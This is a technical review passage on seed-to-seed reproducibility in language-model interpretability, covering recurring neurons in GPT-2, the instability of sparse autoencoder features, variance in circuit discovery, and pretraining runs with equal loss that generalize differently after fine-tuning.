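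The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded most strongly to that letter on its own. Others responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. The recurring neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally strongly active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing.

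However, a neuron can be easy to interpret in one model without recurring in another. Suppose one run has a neuron that responds to the name of any season, and another has a separate neuron for each of the four seasons. All five neurons are easy to interpret, but if the seasons are equally common, the single neuron's correlation with each of the four is only about 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline takes it below the threshold, so the study would count no shared neuron even though both networks detect the same four words. Networks trained on modular addition are a real example, since each neuron follows a clear wave but its frequency can change with the seed.

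The kinds of neurons found at each depth can also recur, even where individual neurons don't. Gurnee and colleagues examined which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely through its outgoing weights. In all five seeds of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote a specific group of tokens, such as years, became more common after the middle of the network. Near the very end, the balance shifted suddenly toward neurons that suppress such a group. Someone describing the late layers of GPT-2 could rely on this pattern in a new run without expecting any particular neuron to reappear.

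In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed shared neurons over training by examining five runs of GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens. They counted matches with each of the other runs separately and averaged the counts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

| Checkpoint | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
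|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Step 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Step 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons depends far more on the threshold than on the checkpoint, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. Most of the shared neurons had therefore formed by step 100,000, but that is a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show how early they appear.

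Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that removing about 94% of the feed-forward neurons did hardly any damage, which is hard to believe. They may have removed only a smaller sample of these neurons. Until the size of that sample is clear, the experiment is weak evidence that the universal neurons matter more than the others.

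### How far the levels can be compared

| Level | Measure | Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Cohen's kappa | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10 per size | About 0.5 |
| Linguistic information | Probe scores | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10 per size | Similar scores and timing |
| Timing of previous-token heads | Correlation of curves over training | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 9 per size | 0.99 on average |
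| Location of disambiguation heads | Layer with the most attention to the cue | Pythia-14M | 9 | Layer 3 in about half, layer 4 in the rest |
| Organization of token predictions | Susceptibility maps | Two-layer transformer, 3M | 4 | Similar large-scale structure |
| Attention heads | Best-match cosine similarity | Eight-layer GPT-style model | 50 | 1.0 in layer 1, about 0.70 in layer 5 |
| Neurons | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 | GPT-2 Small and Medium | 5 per size | 4.2% and just over 1% |

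The table does not establish that attention heads are much more reproducible than neurons, because its figures for the two come from different measures. The 0.70 for heads is an average similarity with no baseline subtracted, while the figures for neurons are the share that passes a strict threshold after subtraction. The figure for heads could be much lower under the method used for neurons, and the figures for neurons would be much higher if they were averages of the raw best correlations. The models, training data and test texts also differ from row to row. A proper ranking would require measuring every level in the same runs, with a chance baseline for each.

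All these models are small. The largest in the table has 410 million weights, and the models that Bali and colleagues trained have at most 124 million. Larger seed sweeps exist but are harder to use. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights in 2024 but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

Results from small models also conflict on whether larger models would be more alike across runs. The predictions of larger Pythia models converged more in late training than those of smaller ones, which suggests that scale makes runs more alike. But GPT-2 Medium had a smaller share of matching neurons than GPT-2 Small, and the difference in stability between the most and least stable layers was greater in deeper models. Larger models might make more similar predictions across runs but produce them with less similar components.

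## How much of the disagreement comes from the interpretability method itself?

Researchers can read attention patterns and neuron activations directly from a model, but many other findings depend on an interpretability tool that makes random choices of its own. A study can therefore involve two kinds of seed. The model seed fixes the random choices in training the model under study. The tool seed fixes the tool's random choices, such as the initial weights of a second network trained on the model's activations, or the sample of prompts used to find a circuit. If both seeds change between two analyses, a finding may fail to recur even though the two models are alike. Researchers can measure the tool's contribution by analyzing the same trained model and changing only the tool seed.

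### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful directions in the space of activations. Their most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

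ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary. The function σ makes the coefficients non-negative and sets most of them to zero. The directions themselves are the columns of W_dec, and researchers call each one a feature, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

In the classic version, σ is a ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest coefficients, so it needs no penalty.

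This loss has near-degenerate solutions even when the model is fixed. Reordering the features doesn't change the loss, which is harmless as long as one matches features before comparing two dictionaries. The loss is also nonconvex, so training can settle in different local optima. The dictionary has far more directions than the activations have dimensions (typically 16,384 versus 768 for GPT-2 Small), so different dictionaries can have exactly the same loss.

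A plane is enough to produce such a tie. Suppose dictionary A has three directions, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary B is the same dictionary rotated by 60°, with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Here is how each rewrites an activation of length 1:

| Angle of the activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 × (0°) | 1.00 × (60°) + 1.00 × (300°) |
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
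| 60° | 1.00 × (0°) + 1.00 × (120°) | 1.00 × (60°) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, using at most two directions for each. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, both dictionaries also have the same average L1 penalty, as does every rotation in between, so the initial weights decide which one training finds. The closest directions in A and B have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a researcher comparing features one by one would conclude that the dictionaries have nothing in common, although they span the same plane.

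Deleting all three features has the same effect in both dictionaries, because it removes everything in the plane, but deleting only one does not. For the activation at 0°, deleting A's first feature leaves nothing, while deleting B's first feature leaves a full-length vector at 300°.

The tie depends on how the activations are distributed in the plane. If they occurred only at 0°, 120° and 240°, A would need one feature per input and B would need two, so A would have the lower L1 penalty. A concept that often occurs on its own should therefore be easier to find again than one that always occurs mixed with its neighbors.

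### What changes with the tool seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share when trained on the same data. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

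In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of their features. After seven more were trained, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner was 0.10. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain it, just as an interpretable neuron in one model may not appear in another.

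ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2, found more than 90% of features in common.

### Stable and unstable features

An average overlap can't tell a researcher which features to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each feature by training 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one as the anchor and calculated, for each of its features, the reappearance probability

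p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. 52% of the features were stable, meaning p̂ was at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, meaning p̂ was at most 0.05. The average is much higher than the 30% in Llama, but the dictionary was eight times smaller, and the matching rule was looser because it ignored the encoder and let several features share a partner.

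Next they deleted features and measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE still explained, and how much the language model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Since unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. On those averages, the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total, yet removing it did far less damage. We would expect this of near-degenerate solutions, because the loss can hardly determine the direction of a feature that barely affects it.

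Stable and unstable features also detect different things. An automatic pipeline described unstable features mostly by spelling, for instance words that start with "Tro", and stable features more often by phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

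The unstable features had something in common across seeds. They filled a smaller part of the activation space, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of one seed's unstable features also captured other seeds' unstable features almost as well as those seeds' own main directions. This alone isn't very surprising, because an arbitrary subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread vectors. A classifier that learned to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE did about equally well on another, which is better evidence.

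Gerasimov and colleagues then reproduced the pattern in artificial data with known features. They scattered 80 directions through a 32-dimensional space and put 20 more in a single plane. TopK autoencoders found the scattered directions in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So the mechanism in the two-dictionary example can produce unstable features, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

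When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the share of stable features collapsed. The recurrence of features in the trained model therefore depends on structure learned in training. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score well.

### Larger dictionaries and more data

Paulo and Belrose found that in Pythia-160M, two seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features as the dictionary grew, even though a larger dictionary has room for more features. Raising k at a fixed dictionary size also lowered this fraction.

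Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose, who regard an SAE as one useful way of decomposing the activations. They propose that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that a good enough dictionary of limited size recovers the most common atoms first. Large dictionaries would then disagree mainly about rare features. To test the theory, they trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. This is compatible with the overlap between seeds falling as dictionaries grow, because the features a small dictionary finds can recur even if many of the extra ones in a large dictionary don't.

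They also prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with as few features per input. This theorem assumes that small groups of atoms are linearly independent, so it doesn't apply to the two rotated dictionaries, which each have three directions in one plane. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on how often real models crowd their features into a few dimensions, which nobody has measured directly.

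In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k. Features with many close neighbors in their own dictionary were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable, as in the crowded plane. Crowding was the best single predictor of which features would recur. Combined with five other easily computed statistics from the same SAE, it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher with only one SAE can therefore estimate which of its features are likely to recur. It remains unclear why crowded features are more stable here.

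In the same study, a poor choice of k sharply reduced agreement between seeds. With k = 64, 64% of features recurred in both other seeds, but with k = 256 only 3.4% did. Most features in the k = 256 dictionary were almost never active, and even among the active ones only about 16% recurred.

More training data makes features more reproducible, but much more slowly than it improves reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, and used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose to compare them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

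| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, ReLU | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a TopK variant that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch. Reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens and nearly equal to it by 25 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have settled. These figures may overstate the agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

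Training on more data doesn't eliminate the disagreement either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Most of these studies also feed the data to every SAE in the same order, and Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match. SAEs from two laboratories that collect their own activations could therefore agree less than the SAEs in these studies.

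### Can a better tool remove the disagreement?

Changing the type of SAE helps, at a price. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
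| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k. The methods in the second and third rows explain nearly the same variance, and the ReLU version is clearly more stable, but it needs almost three times as many features per token. The L1 penalty could be acting like weight decay in the two-weight model, which made both runs reach the same wrong answer. Higher stability alone therefore doesn't prove that the ReLU features describe GPT-2 better.

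Another remedy is to pool features across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had the highest reappearance probability. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and contained far fewer unstable features. It scored slightly better than the standard SAE on two interpretability benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The method requires training several SAEs first, though a modest number was enough. During the final training, some features drifted toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction a little.

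Archetypal SAEs restrict the dictionary to directions that are weighted averages of real activations, in the hope that the data will determine them. They also take their starting dictionary from clusters in the data, so every run begins in the same place. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this shared start is a simpler explanation for their stability, and tests it by removing the restriction while keeping the shared start. The table shows the distance between matched dictionaries from different runs, so lower means more alike.

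| Type | Distance, image model | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the restriction | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

A standard TopK autoencoder with the same shared start reached the same distances as the last row. The restriction therefore made the runs less alike and hurt reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text. A shared start makes results easier to reproduce, but the agreement it produces is no longer evidence about the model, because the runs did not start independently.

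*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement between runs to the encoder. A standard SAE estimates all the coefficients in one step, and training adjusts the dictionary using these rough estimates. The paper's method instead solves a small optimization problem to find the best coefficients for each input before every adjustment. Across two image and two language models, it improved the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six types of SAE. In artificial data with known features, it recovered those features almost perfectly. Methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. This is some evidence that agreement usually accompanies accuracy, at least when the data actually consist of sparse features.

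### Circuit discovery on a fixed model

Circuit discovery doesn't have to train a second network, but it still depends on samples and settings. The usual procedure starts with a prompt and a corrupted version of it:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal along one connection between components with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Record how much the output changes. This is the connection's causal score for that prompt.
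3. Average the scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages as the circuit.

Testing every connection this way is slow, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients, a shortcut called edge attribution patching.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores vary. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the gradient shortcut, it often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty to 10% of the mean. But in step 3, even a small error can move a connection near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

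They then repeated the whole procedure on resampled prompts and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share 72% of their connections. With newly generated prompts, the index was 0.79. The lower figure may exaggerate the instability, because resampling draws from the original prompts with replacement, so each sample contains fewer distinct prompts.

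Choices of method can matter more than the sample. One task is to complete a date range with a later year. For a version of Llama with about a billion weights, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections. Yet the circuits differed from the full model's answer on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither is clearly better. On the other two tasks, the same model's circuits got about 70% or more of the answers wrong. Disagreement between them is less informative, because none explains the behavior well.

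Better estimates or more prompts might make unstable circuits agree, so instability alone doesn't show that several explanations are equally valid. Méloux and colleagues (2026) make this distinction themselves. Finding out whether the ambiguity would remain with perfect measurements requires a network small enough to check completely.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer for every input. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that matched the activations.

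They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". An explanation passed their test if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements in total. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually treat this kind of intervention as strong evidence, but here it didn't distinguish between two incompatible accounts of the same network.

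The count of 85 may overstate the variety, because some circuits could be copies of others with a harmless connection added. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and many explanations are consistent with all four. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Whether the rich training data of a language model would offset its size is an open question.

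### Different parts, same function

One reply is that this ambiguity needn't matter. If an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people control it, a second explanation that does the same doesn't undermine the first. Méloux and colleagues (2025) present this view as reasonable, provided that researchers say what an explanation is for.

The reply depends on evidence that the alternatives agree in function, and equal scores aren't enough to show this. The two circuits for the date task could fail on different prompts, in which case their answers would differ on up to 39% of the prompts.

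Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested functional agreement directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each feature in one SAE, Li found the closest match in an SAE with another seed, removed each of the two from the model in turn, and compared the changes in the model's output:

error = ‖change from the match − change from the feature‖² / ‖change from the feature‖²

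A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a match whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes. Across three settings with 2,560 pairs each, between 12% and 70% passed, but none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

The test also reveals how lenient the usual matching rule is. Li found that one can predict the outcome almost perfectly by applying the same formula at the layer where the features are, without running the rest of the model. There it reduces to

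error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how far the features are active on the same parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the most favorable r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if c is at least 0.87. A pair that barely meets the usual threshold of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51. Many features that earlier studies counted as shared would probably fail as substitutes for one another.

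In language models, Lim and colleagues found that stable features and their matches were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The second-best match had a correlation of almost zero, so the agreement can't be explained by a crowded dictionary containing some nearby direction. But they didn't remove the features, so the features' effect on the model's output is unknown.

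This evidence supports the reply better for groups of features than for single ones. The subspace of the unstable features recurs, and deleting a whole subspace has the same effect in any dictionary that spans it. A claim that one feature controls a behavior needs its own test with a second tool seed.

### When both seeds change at once

The interpretability method limits how similar two models can appear. Suppose someone trained Llama 3 8B twice and got two identical models. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on them with different seeds, would still share only about 30% of their features. An overlap of 25% between two real runs would then be close to the maximum, although without that baseline it looks like strong evidence that the runs differ.

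Using the same seed for the interpretability tool on both models doesn't solve this. The residual streams of two runs can be rotated relative to each other, so the same initial dictionary aligns differently with each. When the coordinates match, a shared seed can create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier finding of similar features in neighboring layers depends on the shared seed.

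For a finding that comes down to a number, such as how many features a behavior depends on, the two contributions add up:

variance of the results = variance between models + average variance between tool seeds on one model

With one run of the interpretability tool per model, we can measure only the total variance, which is the variance between models plus the variance between tool seeds. Averaging K tool runs for each model divides the variance from tool seeds by K. For example, if the variance between models is 1 and the variance between tool seeds is 3, single results have a variance of 4, and averages over ten tool runs have a variance of 1.3.

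*PhysSAE* (2026) is one of the few studies to vary the network's seed and the SAE's seed separately. It trained three SAEs on each of its physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations. After matching, features from different SAEs on the same network had an average similarity of only about 0.35. A measure of how localized causal effects are, however, stayed stable across networks with different seeds. With only one SAE per network, a researcher would have seen features fail to match between networks and could easily have attributed this to the networks rather than the SAEs.

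## Can runs with equal loss behave differently on new inputs or after fine-tuning?

Two runs can differ internally without behaving differently in any way that matters to users. On ordinary test inputs, the real differences between seeds are usually tiny, as Jordan found for image classifiers. Larger differences appear on inputs where the training data barely constrain the model's output, as when the two-weight models gave the same output whenever x₁ = x₂ but different outputs on (1, 0).

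McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS, a test set for detecting shortcuts, the models were fairly consistent in five of the six categories. In the sixth, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later sorted these same models into basins that match their strategies.

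McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained weights, so they couldn't measure the effect of the pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. When the models rated how similar two sentences are, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. They also checked whether the models associated professions with men or women, for instance by comparing "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and was only weakly related to how well a model rated similarity. Judging by their F statistics, the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in this correlation, and the fine-tuning seed for the rest.

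In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) found an even wider range across 25 pretraining seeds. Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. To reduce the correlation, they continued pretraining on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. This treatment lowered it by 0.16 on average, far less than the range between untreated seeds. A researcher who compared one treated model with an untreated model from another seed could easily conclude that the treatment makes the bias worse.

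Larger models show the same mixture of stable and unstable properties. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of questions for which they never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights from three seeds. A preliminary phase of training on synthetic data raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

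### Two clusters of outcomes

A range such as 0% to 66% doesn't show whether the runs are spread evenly or fall into groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough small transformers to tell the difference, with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

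This offers an explanation for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. To take invented numbers, suppose that a successful run scores 95% and a failed run 5%, and that the chance of success rises gradually with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
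| Largest | 90% | 86% | 95% |

Someone who trains one model per size has a 68% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, and the size at which it occurs is random. The average over many seeds rises smoothly with size.

The addition models followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, except between two layers and three, where successful runs first appeared. So there is a minimum size, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. The clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy, which counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong, with a continuous measure based on the loss.

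Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers took the pretrained model Qwen2.5, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with half a billion weights split into two clusters, one with accuracy near 0% and the other at 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the clusters mainly separate models that answer in the required format from models that don't. The 80 runs also started with mostly the same pretrained weights, so we can't infer from them how often complete pretraining runs would split.

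A grammar experiment comes closer to a choice between near-degenerate solutions. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move the first one. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" When 90% of the other sentences in the training data favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger model was more consistent, but two of them could give different answers on every test sentence.

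### Equal pretraining loss, unequal fine-tuning

Differences between runs can also remain hidden until someone fine-tunes the models. Yang and Park (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The training text refers to each city only by an identifier and states geometric facts, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728. A model that learns to predict these facts comes to represent the cities' positions, and a linear readout can recover their coordinates from its fifth-layer activations. Yang and Park trained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order.

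Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task: given four cities, output the signed angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both regions, so a model needed a map that placed them in the same coordinate system. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most frequent answer scores 0.10. They counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models that had never seen the regions together reached up to 0.20.

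The pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, but the test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most runs failed; 216 of the 278 scored 0.205 or lower, and only 15 scored 0.30 or higher. The failed runs had still learned the fine-tuning task within each region, where the median accuracy across all runs was 0.89. Runs with lower pretraining loss generalized somewhat better (r = −0.41), but only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss scored at least 0.30, about as many as a random choice would give. Test scores still varied widely when Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each had reached the same held-out loss.

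The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Across 43 randomly chosen models fine-tuned ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance in the scores. It explained only about 30% for the gender associations in BERT, so how much each stage matters depends on the task and the models.

To find out whether good runs had lucky initial weights or a lucky data order, Yang and Park took ten seeds, paired each seed's initial weights with every other seed's data order, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). The initial weights of the best original run averaged only 0.15 with other data orders. One new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the original runs it drew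 from (0.30 and 0.25).

Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between the initial weights and the data order. But we would see the same result if changing either one had the same effect as drawing a new seed, as the instability of early training suggests. Of the new combinations, 16% scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the original runs. The grid has only one run per combination, so it can't show whether repeating a combination would give the same score, or whether different hardware rounding would be enough to change it.

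### Does the representation cause the difference?

Yang and Park hypothesized that a model's internal map determines how well it generalizes after fine-tuning. In the first of several interventions, they gave models the correct map. A learned linear function turned each city's true coordinates into a vector, which they added to the residual stream wherever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score was 0.90, compared with 0.17 without the vectors. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city still had its own consistent vector but the geometry was wrong, and the score was again 0.17. Correct geometry is therefore sufficient for good generalization in this world. But ordinary runs build their own maps, so this experiment alone doesn't show that differences between those maps explain the differences in scores.

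For better evidence, Yang and Park copied the map of one of the three best runs into poor runs. They continued pretraining the poor run on ordinary text, with an extra term in the objective that pulls its layer-5 activations h₅ toward those of the good run:

extra term = ‖h₅(poor run) − h₅(good run)‖²

They kept this term during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor run to match the good run's next-token probabilities. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning. Its last column is for a model that had learned a separate map for each region.

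| Treatment | Poor run A | Poor run B | Model with separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying behavior | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying behavior, with 5 times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 | – |
| Copying the representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying behavior brought the outputs closer to the good run's, but the scores didn't improve. The KL divergence from the good run fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for run A and from 0.10 to 0.02 for run B. The lack of improvement fits the theory of identifiability, in which even exactly equal outputs don't constrain intermediate layers. Copying the representation worked well only if the extra term stayed on during fine-tuning. Without it, run A's score briefly reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damaged the copied map.

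The models with separate maps were pretrained on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Such text hardly determines how the two maps lie relative to each other, since rotating one leaves every distance within it unchanged. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above 0.20. Yang and Park then trained some of them on the missing relations before testing, but none of those 25 runs passed the threshold either. Copying the activations of a normally trained model did join the maps, even though the fine-tuning examples never combined the two regions.

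Another intervention added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept each model's layer-5 activations close to their recent values, so the model could reshape its map only slowly. Under this penalty, many poor runs could no longer learn even the examples within each region, where accuracy now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The correlation between this accuracy and generalization to mixed regions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Yang and Park conclude that poor runs normally fit the task by distorting their maps, whereas good runs can learn it with the maps they have. In support of this, the models whose weights changed least in ordinary fine-tuning tended to generalize best.

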